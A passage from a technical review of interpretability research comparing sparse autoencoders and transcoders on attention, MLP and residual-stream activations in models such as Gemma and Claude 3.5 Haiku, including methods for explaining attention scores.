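| Gemma-7B, layer 20 | MLP output | 24.4 | 0.0177 | 0.146 | 87.8% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20 | Residual stream | 28.0 | 0.2505 | 17.0 | 98.5% |
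| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16 | z_cat | 25.0 | 0.0057 | 0.035 | 83.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16 | MLP output | 21.9 | 0.0100 | 0.040 | 75.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16 | Residual stream | 18.9 | 0.3347 | 9.7 | 96.6% |

In Gemma-7B, the residual stream SAE raises the loss about 70 times as much as the attention SAE and 14 times as much as the MLP SAE. The residual stream SAE still looks best on loss recovered, because that measure uses zeroed activations as its baseline, which favours the residual stream.

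The Gated design improved reconstruction at all three sites, most of all on the residual stream. For standard SAEs with a similar L0 in layer 20 of Gemma-7B, delta loss was 0.0051 on z_cat, 0.0252 on the MLP output and 0.4855 on the residual stream. Gated SAEs reduced delta loss by about 30% at the first two sites and by almost half on the residual stream, even though the standard SAEs had 50% more features.

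The attention SAEs also did not always have the most dead features, the problem that Wang and colleagues linked to low rank. In the table, 6% of the attention features for Gemma-7B are dead, compared with 1% of the residual stream features. For Pythia-2.8B, 21% of the attention features are dead, compared with 61% of the residual stream features.

### Why the same relative error does more damage in the stream

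Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that the gap in delta loss arises because a single attention layer or MLP usually contributes only a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output is small compared with the total.

Suppose the stream has a length of 100 and an attention layer adds a vector of length 10. For simplicity, take these lengths as distances from the mean activation, and let each SAE make an error equal to 10% of the length of its input:

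| SAE reconstructs | Length of input | Length of error | FVU | Error relative to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer's contribution | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Whole residual stream | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 10% |

The two SAEs have the same FVU, but the second adds an error vector ten times as long to the residual stream. If the model's loss rises with the square of small errors, the second SAE's delta loss will be 100 times as high. The gap between attention and the residual stream in Gemma-7B is of the same order of magnitude. The example treats all directions as equally important, which they aren't, and ignores the normalisation in Gemma 2.

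The conjecture also implies that a sublayer with a large contribution should be hard to replace. The MLP in layer 27, the last layer of Gemma-7B, is an example. Zeroing its output raises the model's loss from 2.54 to 26.11. Replacing its output with the reconstruction from a Gated SAE with an L0 of 23 raises the loss to 3.48. This delta loss of 0.94 is not far below the 1.46 of a residual stream SAE at the same layer with an L0 of 26.

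In this layer, zeroing the MLP output raises the loss more than zeroing the whole stream, which gives a loss of 12.45. An all-zero stream at the end of the model gives every token the same score, and a uniform guess among about 256,000 tokens has a loss of ln(256,000), or 12.45. Without its last MLP, the model does worse than a uniform guess because it assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

The attention SAEs in the same layer showed a different anomaly. One with an L0 of 16.5 lowered the model's loss by 0.03, for a loss recovered of 105.7%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that replacing z_cat with its mean also lowered the loss at this site, which they attribute to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's training data. A reconstruction can therefore have an excellent delta loss because it discards information that is unhelpful on the test text.

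### What a low delta loss leaves out

Attention and residual stream SAEs replace different amounts of the model's computation, so a low delta loss doesn't show that an attention dictionary is better than a residual stream dictionary. With an attention SAE in layer 20, the exact outputs of all earlier sublayers still reach later layers through the residual stream. A residual stream SAE after layer 20 has to reconstruct all of that information.

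A rough calculation shows how much this matters. By the end of layer 20, 21 attention layers and 21 MLPs have contributed to the stream. Suppose each had an SAE with the same delta loss as the ones for layer 20 of Gemma-7B, and that these losses simply added up when all the SAEs were in place. The total would be

21 × (0.0035 + 0.0177) ≈ 0.45

which is more than the 0.25 of the residual stream SAE. The sublayer SAEs would also use about 1,000 active features per token, compared with 28. Losses differ between layers and errors can interact, so the true total could be far from 0.45. But attention and MLP SAEs clearly lose much of their apparent advantage when they have to represent as much as the residual stream SAE does.

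FVU avoids this problem, but it also counts errors that have little effect on later layers, such as those in directions of z_cat that W_O nearly removes. Roughly equal FVU therefore means the three sites are about equally easy to reconstruct with a given number of features, but the features may not be equally useful.

Averages over all tokens also hide how reconstruction error changes with position in the text, which differs between sites. Lieberum and colleagues measured this using SAEs with 131K features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. At all three sites, the error was close to zero at the start and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For attention SAEs, it kept rising until about the hundredth token and then stayed almost flat. For MLP SAEs, it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. For residual stream SAEs, it levelled off more gradually than for attention SAEs.

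The researchers speculate that attention layers do more when there is more earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do much of their work on short phrases. If so, evaluating SAEs on short texts will make attention outputs look easier to reconstruct than they are on long texts.

### Interpretability ratings by site

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also asked people to judge whether features had a clear explanation. Five raters assessed 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and seven assessed 192 from Gemma-7B, with equal numbers of features from each of the three sites. They labelled each feature as interpretable, uninterpretable or possibly interpretable, judging mainly from its strongest examples.

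The labels did not differ significantly between sites (p = 0.92). With 114 features per site, spread over several layers and two SAE designs, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The raters also differed in how they used the labels. Because of a technical problem, they rated the Gemma attention features separately and knew which site these came from, although the rating was meant to be blind.

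The choice of SAE design seemed to matter more for MLP outputs than for attention or the residual stream. On a scale from 0 (uninterpretable) to 2 (interpretable), Gated SAEs scored 0.40 points higher than standard SAEs on MLP outputs, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.63. The difference was close to zero at the other two sites.

The Gemma Scope releases add little evidence on this question. Lieberum and colleagues reproduce human ratings for SAEs at all three sites in three layers of Gemma 2 9B, but they group the ratings by SAE design, and the ratings differed little between designs. McDougall and colleagues use a language model to explain features and test the explanations, but report results only for the residual stream.

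### Circuits that use all three sites

Lieberum and colleagues covered every sublayer largely so that others could trace circuits through larger models, as Marks, Rager and colleagues had done in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a small Pythia model. The method starts from a pair of texts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure m of the model's behaviour, such as its score for "are" minus its score for "is". It then works as follows:

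1. At every site, write the activation vector as a sum of SAE features plus the reconstruction error. Keeping the error ensures that the model behaves exactly as before.
2. Record how each feature's activation changes from one text to the other.
3. Multiply that change by the gradient of m with respect to the feature. This estimates how much m would change if the feature took its value from the other text.
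4. Keep the features with the largest estimated effects, then estimate the connections between them in a similar way.

For example, suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 4 on the second text and 0 on the first. If the gradient of m is 0.5, removing the feature should lower m by about 2. The estimate assumes the gradient stays constant as the activation changes. To reduce this error, the team also averaged the gradient over several points between the two activations, a technique called integrated gradients.

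In such a circuit, residual stream features can show where the model represents a plural subject, while attention and MLP features can show which layers moved that information to the verb's position and turned it into a preference for "are". But because the residual stream carries signals forward, the same signal can appear as a feature in many layers, and the number of features in a circuit then overstates the number of separate steps.

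Reconstruction errors also make up a large part of these circuits. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that the method leaves many error terms in its results, which nobody can interpret. When Marks, Rager and colleagues removed the residual stream errors, their circuits reproduced much less of the model's behaviour. Removing the attention and MLP errors had less effect, which fits the delta losses in the Gemma models.

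Errors can also build up when a researcher replaces activations at several layers at once. *ReSAE* is meant to prevent this on the residual stream by training each SAE only on what a linear prediction from an earlier layer misses. The Gemma Scope suites have no equivalent for combinations of attention, MLP and residual stream SAEs, which were trained separately.

For MLPs, DeepMind has moved towards transcoders. Lieberum and colleagues trained one set for Gemma 2 2B and found that it raised the model's loss more than MLP output SAEs did at the same L0. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the reverse in GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that transcoders may work less well on larger or newer models, that JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than transcoders, or that the difference may come from other training details or a mistake in one of the implementations.

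McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model. They also trained versions with an added linear path from input to output, so that features don't have to represent MLP behaviour that a single matrix can capture. This lowered FVU at a given L0. The suite also has dictionaries that span several layers of the residual stream and, for the two smallest models, transcoders that span all the MLPs. For attention, it has only single-layer SAEs.

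### DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, between the two releases, DeepMind's interpretability team announced it was giving basic SAE research a lower priority. The team had tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes, which learn a direction for a known concept from labelled examples, worked better and used less compute. The team still considered SAEs useful, but doubted they would transform interpretability and thought the field had invested too much in them.

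This result is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept when labelled examples exist. It is much weaker evidence against using them to find out what an attention head does, because a researcher has to know what to look for before training a probe.

In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about new SAE designs than about tracing large circuits and investigating strange behaviour in real models. Their list of open problems includes finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simpler methods. It omits the question of whether attention superposition occurs in practice, which was also on the 2024 list.

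Attention dictionaries remain less prominent in later work. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats residual stream SAEs and MLP transcoders as the two dominant sparse replacement networks, and considers attention layers interpretable enough without a replacement because they compute relations between tokens. But as the DFA examples showed, attention weights alone don't identify what a head copies.

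## Anthropic's tests of value vectors, layer outputs and multi-token transcoders

Each attention SAE in Gemma Scope covers the head outputs of a single layer. In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic reported on several alternatives in *Progress on Attention*. They trained sparse networks on value vectors, on attention layer outputs, and on the whole step from an attention layer's input to its output, mainly to find out whether models spread one attention behaviour over several heads or layers. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

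### One dictionary for the value vectors of two layers

The clearest induction heads in Jermyn and colleagues' 18-layer model were in layers 4 and 10. The researchers trained one SAE on the concatenated value vectors of all the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third to reconstruct both sets at once.

Anthropic compared the joint SAE with the two separate SAEs combined, using the sum of their L0s. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, the joint SAE used about half as many active features for the same normalised error. At the same L0, its error was about 0.3 lower.

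One would expect a halving if the two layers shared all their features. Suppose 20 features are active in each layer, and every feature in layer 4 always occurs with a partner in layer 10. Separate dictionaries need 40 active features, while a joint dictionary can store each pair as one feature and needs only 20. Jermyn and colleagues consider the result significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

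Their way of combining the errors may exaggerate the advantage. They added the two normalised errors and divided by √2, without defining the normalisation. If normalised error means FVU and the two layers have equal variance, the combined error should be the average of the two. For two SAEs with an FVU of 0.5 each, the average is 0.5, but the formula gives (0.5 + 0.5)/√2, or about 0.71. That difference would account for 0.21 of the 0.3 gap in this example. Dividing by √2 would be right under some other normalisations, such as dividing the squared error by the square root of the number of dimensions.

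### Value vectors before or after mixing

*Progress on Attention* also doesn't make clear whether the team took the vectors before or after attention mixed them. "Value vector" normally means v, the vector before mixing, and *HeadVis*, which has three of the same authors, uses the term this way. But the head output z has the same number of coordinates as v, so someone could loosely describe z_cat in the same way.

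The difference affects what the shared features mean. Before mixing, all the value vectors of one layer at one token, joined together, are

v_cat = W_V LN(x)

where x is the residual vector at that token and W_V stacks the value matrices of all the heads. In GPT-2 Small, this W_V has 768 rows and 768 columns. If it has an inverse, v_cat contains exactly the same information as the normalised residual vector, in different coordinates. A dictionary for v_cat therefore describes what the heads could copy from a token, even if no later token attends to it.

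In that case, layers 4 and 10 could share features even if their heads don't work together. If layer 2 writes to the residual stream that a text is French, and nothing removes this information, the value vectors in both layers can contain it. Shi and colleagues describe this as a general problem with training one dictionary per layer, because each dictionary may relearn the same persistent feature. Crosscoders avoid this repetition because their features read from and write to several layers. The joint value SAE would then work much like a crosscoder for the residual stream.

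The same result would be better evidence about attention if it appeared after mixing. The head outputs at the second "Michael" contain only what the heads moved there, so a shared feature would mean that heads in both layers moved related information to that token. Even then, layer 10 might only be repeating what layer 4 had done.

The sparsity penalty also favours merging signals that occur together, as it does for two heads in one layer. Training a joint SAE on the residual stream before layers 4 and 10 would be a useful control. If it also needed half the L0 of two separate SAEs, persistent features could explain the whole result.

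### Attention features in attribution graphs

Jermyn and colleagues also trained SAEs on attention layer outputs. As in earlier work, the features were broadly interpretable and included induction and successor features. The team then combined these SAEs with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT feature reads the residual stream before one MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and later ones.

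Anthropic uses CLTs to build attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at a particular prediction. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes the nodes of these graphs as the token embeddings, the active CLT features and the score of the predicted token. Each edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another. The effects are linear because the method freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors. Extra nodes hold the transcoders' errors, so the replacement model reproduces the original exactly on the prompt being analysed.

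These graphs contain no attention features, although only attention moves information between tokens. An edge from a feature at "Jordan" to a feature at a later "Michael" sums every possible route through the heads in between. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer, a signal has 13 options at each layer, because it can pass through any one head or skip the layer. That gives 2,197 combinations over three layers and about 4.8 million over six, before counting the different tokens a signal could pass through.

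Attention output SAEs break these routes into steps. Each active feature marks a layer and a token to which attention moved information, and researchers can look up other texts that activate the feature. A signal that passes through two attention layers appears in the graph as two features.

Jermyn and colleagues found the attention features only moderately useful, and less useful than they had expected. The features often resembled transcoder features already in the graph or were predictable from their neighbours. Copying a name is probably an example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the transcoder graph already contains a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". An attention feature for the copied name would show which layer did the copying, but not why the model attended to "Sally", which is more interesting.

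The team mentions two other drawbacks. The heads that contribute to a feature vary from prompt to prompt, so the feature can't be assigned to fixed heads. Its activations are also visible only at the receiving token, not at the source. The fixed decoder slices of a z_cat SAE reduce the first problem, and DFA reduces the second, whether the SAE is trained on activations before or after W_O.

The main practical advantage is that the SAEs can train on one token position at a time. In GPT-2 Small, a training example would be a single vector of 768 numbers. A network that also uses attention patterns needs the whole text at once, and for 128 tokens the patterns of one layer contain 12 × 128 × 128 = 196,608 numbers.

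### Attention features that span layers

The team also tried attention features that span several layers. They have to read the attention output they help to reconstruct, because the residual stream at one token doesn't contain everything that attention will bring from other tokens. These features gave lower error for a given L0 and somewhat simpler graphs than CLTs combined with ordinary attention output SAEs.

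Jermyn and colleagues take this as some further evidence that attention representations extend across layers. Persistence in the residual stream is a less obvious explanation here, because an attention layer's output contains only what that layer adds. However, several layers may each copy the same information from the same token, and a shared feature would then let the dictionary store it once.

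Three months later, Kamath and colleagues chose a different site for their attribution graphs. They had tried attention output SAEs and multi-token transcoders, but the errors accumulated in the residual stream across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. The same effect made the combined delta loss of many sublayer SAEs so high in the rough calculation for Gemma-7B.

They used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead. An edge between adjacent layers can pass through only one attention layer, so these SAEs also avoid the exponential number of routes. But effects through the MLPs, which are linear with transcoders, are not linear with these SAEs, so they may hold only for the prompt under study.

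Other researchers still combine transcoders with attention features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B that show transcoder features alongside units from a sparse replacement for the attention layers. A team at Fudan University developed the method.

### How a multi-token transcoder works

Unlike an ordinary transcoder, a multi-token transcoder (MTC) reads the residual vectors of a whole text at a layer's input. It predicts either the attention layer output or the residual stream after the layer, at every position. Each feature works in four steps:

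1. An encoder computes the feature's activation a_j at every source token j, much as in an SAE.
2. The feature combines the attention patterns of the model's heads into a pattern of its own. Its learned weight for each head is called a head loading.
3. This pattern moves the activations from the source tokens to the receiving tokens.
4. At each receiving token, a decoder multiplies the result by the feature's decoder direction d and adds it to the prediction.

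In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

P_ij = c_0 I_ij + c_1 A_ij^1 + … + c_H A_ij^H

g_i = Σ_j P_ij a_j

Here A^k is the attention pattern of head k, and c_k is the feature's loading on that head. The extra pattern I, in which every token attends only to itself, lets the MTC imitate the residual connection and computations that need no information from other tokens. The feature contributes g_i d to the prediction at token i.

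The example uses a text with only two tokens, "Jordan" followed by "Michael", and a layer with two heads. The first three rows of the table give the attention patterns. The last column combines them using the loadings in the bottom row.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Self-pattern I | Combined pattern P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael" attends to "Jordan" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.65 |
| "Michael" attends to itself | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.65 |
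| "Jordan" attends to itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loading | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | |

If the encoder gives "Jordan" an activation of 3 and "Michael" an activation of 0, the values after moving are

at "Michael": 0.65 × 3 − 0.65 × 0 = 1.95

at "Jordan": 0 × 3 = 0

The feature therefore adds 1.95 d at "Michael" and nothing at "Jordan". Without the negative loading on the self-pattern, it would also have added something at "Jordan", because the first token in a text can attend only to itself.

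Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer multi-token transcoder (MTC) features to attention output features for two reasons. Researchers can examine both the tokens an MTC feature copies from and the tokens it writes to, and the feature's loadings on the heads are the same for every text. But MTCs take their attention patterns from the original model, so they don't explain those patterns either.

Training minimises the squared prediction error plus the usual sparsity penalty on the encoder's activations and a penalty on pre-threshold values below zero. The second penalty gives inactive features a gradient that pushes them towards activation, which the team found an easy and effective way to avoid dead features. It often has to be many orders of magnitude weaker than the sparsity penalty, because most features are inactive on most tokens.

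### What the features moved

Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s, or the first break in a repeating pattern in code. Another tracked negative sentiment that the text was about to reverse. It wrote with a positive sign before the reversal and a negative sign after it.

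Many features attended only to the current token when the multi-token transcoder predicted the residual stream after the layer, which includes the MLP's contribution. Far fewer did when it predicted only the attention layer output. Those that remained suggest that attention heads also do some processing of the current token alone.

Features with similar loadings often had related functions. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and sometimes several had almost identical loadings. Other clusters of features seemed to track the current token's place in a sentence, predict delimiters, or perform induction in code.

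The team also used these clusters to study how much information an attention behaviour moves. Like a feature of an attention output SAE, an MTC feature writes in only one direction, as Luger and colleagues later noted. The MTC therefore needs many features with similar loadings if a head copies a range of contents in the same way. The cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, rather than splitting, as one might have expected, into many small clusters for simple rules, such as one word making another more likely, and a few large ones for general copying. Clustering the features of the two-layer value SAE gave similar results.

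This suggests a continuum rather than two distinct types of behaviour. However, the team used k-means, which divides data into the requested number of clusters whether or not it has natural groups. The result held for a wide range of cluster numbers, but it remains weak evidence about how the model organises attention.

### Testing whether "where" and "what" are linked

If where a head attends were independent of what it copies, researchers could train an SAE on the residual stream without considering attention and then trace how heads move its features. A multi-token transcoder (MTC) should do better if attention and copying are linked, because it jointly learns what to move and how to move it.

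In the first test, Jermyn and colleagues passed each ordinary SAE feature through whichever head moved it most in a given text. MTC features looked only slightly cleaner and easier to interpret on the same texts. The comparison was biased against SAE features because they could use only one head at a time, but also in their favor because that head could change from text to text, while an MTC feature's loadings are fixed.

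For the second test, Anthropic's researchers trained one encoder with two decoders. The first decoder reconstructed the encoder's input, as in an ordinary SAE. The second used the same activations to model attention and moved each feature through a single head. They trained the encoder only on the first decoder's errors, so it learned nothing about attention.

The resulting features were much harder to interpret than those of ordinary MTCs, including MTCs limited to one head per feature. Many attended broadly or had several unrelated uses. The combined model had somewhat lower error than single-head MTCs when very few features were active and errors were large. Otherwise, its error was about equal or substantially higher.

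The team concludes that where attention moves information and what information it moves are probably linked. But the MTC may also do better because an SAE has to represent everything at its site, including information that no head moves, while an MTC can use all its features for what does move. This would help the MTC even if the same information could travel along any attention pattern. The clusters of related features with similar loadings are more direct evidence of a link, though Jermyn and colleagues give only examples of them.

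### Evidence that several heads share one behaviour

To test for attention superposition within a layer, Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs in which each feature could use only its largest head loading. These single-head versions usually needed two to four times the L0 to reach the same error. Their features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated or didn't fit the feature's usual pattern. The researchers call these results a moderate update in favour of attention superposition.

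A toy model that Anthropic described in January 2024 gives the result some support. It started with five artificial heads, each with its own sparse attention pattern and sparse weights for reading and writing. A smaller model then had to reproduce their combined effect with only two heads, each a learned mixture of the original five. The mixtures had a geometry much like that in *Toy Models of Superposition*. When the weights were dense, the researchers tended not to see superposition. The team treats the performance of MTCs as a test of the hypothesis partly because MTCs combine attention patterns in the same way as the toy model.

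The toy model shows that superposition can occur between heads, but the researchers built its five features in advance, whereas nobody knows the true features of a real model. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a separate study inspired by Anthropic's work, warned that apparent superposition might only mean that researchers had misunderstood the model's algorithm or described it in an unnatural basis. The same concern applies to MTC features in a language model.

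Redundant heads could also explain much of the result. If three induction heads each copy "Jordan", and each is easy to understand by itself, a normal MTC can represent them with one feature that has three loadings. A single-head MTC needs three features, which triples the L0 even though no behaviour is hidden across the heads. This is plausible because the known circuit for choosing between two names in GPT-2 Small includes three induction heads in layer 5 alone.

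Normal MTC features can also subtract one pattern from another, as in the "Jordan" example. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Limiting each feature to one pattern removes this ability, so some of the lost performance may be unrelated to how the model distributes its behaviours.

Other evidence has similar weaknesses. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* describes a sparse replacement for attention layers. About 25% of the units it learned were spread over several original heads. One unit for Pythia-160M predicted "you" by induction and was split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. But both heads perform induction on their own, so they may do the same job. The paper also cites SAE features that draw on several heads, but the sparsity penalty can create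 such features even when the model uses the heads' signals separately.

Backup heads complicate the evidence for sharing across layers. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating the name "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change the inputs to attention in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to the name, heads in later layers start attending to it. A behaviour can therefore appear to need many heads even when fewer normally produce it.

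Jermyn and colleagues ended their 2025 report more confident that attention superposition exists within and across layers. A year later, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, still had no confirmed example of it. These positions are compatible because the earlier evidence consists of average differences in L0 and error, while confirming an example would require identifying a specific behaviour and the heads that share it.

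Luger and colleagues describe two kinds of example that would be convincing. In one, a behaviour would be hard to interpret from any single head but clear from several heads together. In the other, a feature would be hidden in the weak activations of many heads that each seem to do something else when strongly active. Heads that each perform an understandable part of a larger task don't qualify.

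The amount of spreading may also depend on how a model was trained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares CLT attribution graphs for ordinary GPT-2 with graphs for a version trained further to make its attention patterns sparse. On average, explaining 90% of an edge's attribution took 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse version and 16.1 times fewer pairs of attending and attended tokens. In one example, where the model had to name the opposite of "large", the number of heads fell from more than forty to five. Some of the spreading in ordinary GPT-2 therefore seems avoidable, though the comparison doesn't show whether the extra heads were in superposition, redundant, or doing different things.

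## Explaining why a head attends where it does

Asked which year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". Anthropic's first attribution graph for this prompt had a direct edge from the "B" in the list to the prediction "B". Kamath and colleagues point out that this edge doesn't explain why the model chose "B". Attention heads copied the letter, and the attention pattern determined which of the three letters they copied.

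None of the attention dictionaries described so far can explain this step. A dictionary on value vectors shows what the heads could copy from each option, and one on head outputs or attention layer outputs shows what arrived after the selection. Multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model. Transcoder graphs still have the same gap, since *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also freezes the attention patterns and so omits any effect features have on them.

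### Scores as sums over feature pairs

Before the softmax, a head's attention score for the current token i and source token j is the dot product of a query and a key. Since the query is W_Q x_i and the key is W_K x_j, the score is

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Here x_i and x_j are normalised residual vectors, and the formula omits constant offsets and the division by the square root of the head dimension. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector if the other stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues therefore replace both vectors by their SAE features and multiply out. If f_m and d_m are the activation and decoder direction of feature m, the result is

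s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n f_m(x_i) f_n(x_j) (d_mᵀ W_QK d_n) + terms with offsets and reconstruction errors

As in direct feature attribution, this requires treating the normalisation divisors as constants.

Suppose two features are active at the end of the multiple-choice prompt: "an answer letter is due", with an activation of 2, and "open bracket", with an activation of 1. At "1945", the active features are "correct answer", with an activation of 3, and "year", with an activation of 2. With made-up weights, the four pairs could contribute as follows:

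| Query feature | Key feature | d_mᵀ W_QK d_n | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter due (2) | Correct answer (3) | 0.5 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 |
| Answer letter due (2) | Year (2) | 0.1 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Open bracket (1) | Correct answer (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Open bracket (1) | Year (2) | −0.1 | 1 × 2 × −0.1 = −0.2 |

The score for "1945" is 3.2. At "1776" and "1865", "correct answer" is inactive and "year" has the same activation as at "1945", so each scores 0.2. If these were the only tokens, the softmax would give "1945" about 91% of the attention and the other two about 4.5% each.

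The "year" pairs don't affect this choice, because they add 0.2 to all three scores, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. A pair can therefore contribute a lot to a score without helping to explain the pattern, so one has to compare scores across positions to see whether it helps. Kamath and colleagues compute the contributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to identify the ones that keep a head from attending elsewhere.

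This analysis suits residual stream dictionaries because queries and keys both come from the residual stream. A dictionary for one sublayer covers only what that sublayer added, while a head may respond to anything in the stream. The drawback is the number of terms, since 50 active features at each position give 2,500 feature pairs for one head and one pair of tokens. Friedman and colleagues mention this quadratic growth as a weakness of their rules, which usually consider one feature pair at a time.

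Many newer models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. W_QK then varies with the distance between the two tokens, and positional information that isn't in the residual stream affects the attention score. Kamath and colleagues say their method extends to such models. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* tries to express the score with a single fixed matrix instead.

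### Tracing attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To use these sums in an attribution graph, one must first know which heads matter. Kamath and colleagues calculate a loading for every head on every edge between features in adjacent layers. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the loading of head k is

f_s f_t (d_tᵀ W_O^k W_V^k d_s) × A^k

where A^k is the attention that the head pays from the target's token to the source's token. They then list the feature pairs behind the scores of the heads with the largest loadings.

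In the multiple-choice prompt, a fairly small set of heads carried the edges from option B. "Correct answer" features on the key side raised these heads' scores by interacting with both the constant offset on the query side, which gives the heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers, and query features indicating that a multiple-choice answer was due. The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them at A or C, and report that the experiments validated the mechanism. They couldn't work out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

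The same analysis adds to the standard account of induction. When "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", the heads that copy "Sally" respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads stopped the induction, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead. In a longer prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", a second mention of "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and the "name of aunt or uncle" features at the two positions also matched each other. The cross terms between these pairs were weak, so the head combined at least two separate comparisons.

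When asking a model whether a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues expected it to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Whether the prompt said "yellow" or "red", much the same features at "banana" fed into the features that led to the answer, and only the heads that carried them differed. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. Each group wrote its own result to the residual stream. The comparison takes place in the queries and keys, so a dictionary of what the heads copied would have missed it.

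An intervention supports this account. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature, only in the queries of these heads, changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. These experiments are good evidence for the mechanisms in the prompts studied, but a few successful cases don't show how often the method works.

### Training dictionaries on the attention pattern

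A residual stream SAE also learns features for information that doesn't affect where a given head attends. *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2024 project supervised by Lee Sharkey, instead trained two small transcoders to reproduce the attention patterns of a whole layer. One predicted every head's queries from the residual stream, and the other predicted the keys. The main loss compared the resulting patterns with the original ones, so it barely penalized errors in attention scores that the softmax reduces to almost nothing.

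The researchers trained these transcoders on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, with 2,400 features for queries and 2,400 for keys. In each set, between 14 and 20 features were active per token. Each layer has 12 heads, which gives about 69 million combinations of a query feature, a key feature and a head. A learned mask removed more than 99.9% of them and left 25,000 to 51,000, with little damage to the attention patterns. In a brief trial, dictionaries trained to reconstruct the queries and keys themselves needed about 16,000 features to reproduce the patterns comparably well.

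This suggests that much of what queries and keys contain is irrelevant to where heads attend. But 80–95% of the features died, and many of the rest were hard to interpret. The method also has to start from the full table of combinations, which grows with the product of the two dictionary sizes.

Anthropic's "QK diagonalization" avoids the table. Jermyn and colleagues train one encoder on a head's queries and another on its keys, and let the first query feature interact only with the first key feature, the second only with the second, and so on:

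s_ij ≈ Σ_m a_m(q_i) b_m(k_j)

Here a_m and b_m are the activations of the two halves of feature m. With 1,000 features on each side, there are 1,000 possible interactions instead of a million. Training minimises the error in the attention pattern after the softmax, plus several sparsity penalties.

In this form, a normalised error of about 0.25 or less was difficult to reach with an L0 well below the head dimension. This is a serious problem because each attention score is a dot product, which is already a sum over coordinates. GPT-2 Small has 64 coordinates per head, so a decomposition with 64 active features would be no simpler than the query and key themselves.

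In almost every version the team tried, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect on attention scores, however many features there were in total. In versions trained on one head, most of the other features were dead or rarely active. In versions trained on several heads at once, the other features tended to cancel out, with half raising the scores and half lowering them. The induction features were often easy to interpret and more elaborate than simple token matching. For example, one matched surnames, and another matched syllables beginning with C or K.

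Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from restricting each side to one number rather than from the training. They therefore tried features whose halves are short vectors that interact through a dot product. Such a feature could compare many possible tokens at once, whereas the single-number form may need a separate feature for each. The "Aunt Mary Sue" example doesn't settle whether vectors are needed, since two single-number features could represent its two comparisons.

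### Decomposing scores without a dictionary

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split attention scores without training anything. They took the singular value decomposition of W_QK, extended to include the constant offsets. It writes the matrix as a sum of at most 64 simple parts for a head in GPT-2 Small, so the score becomes

s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

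The vectors u_k are perpendicular to each other, as are the vectors v_k. On 256 prompts for indirect object identification, a few large positive terms usually stood out. To separate them from noise, Franco and Crovella discarded the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. They typically kept 20 or fewer terms, often only two or three. They then looked for earlier heads that had written along the corresponding directions, and generally found heads already known to work with the one under study.

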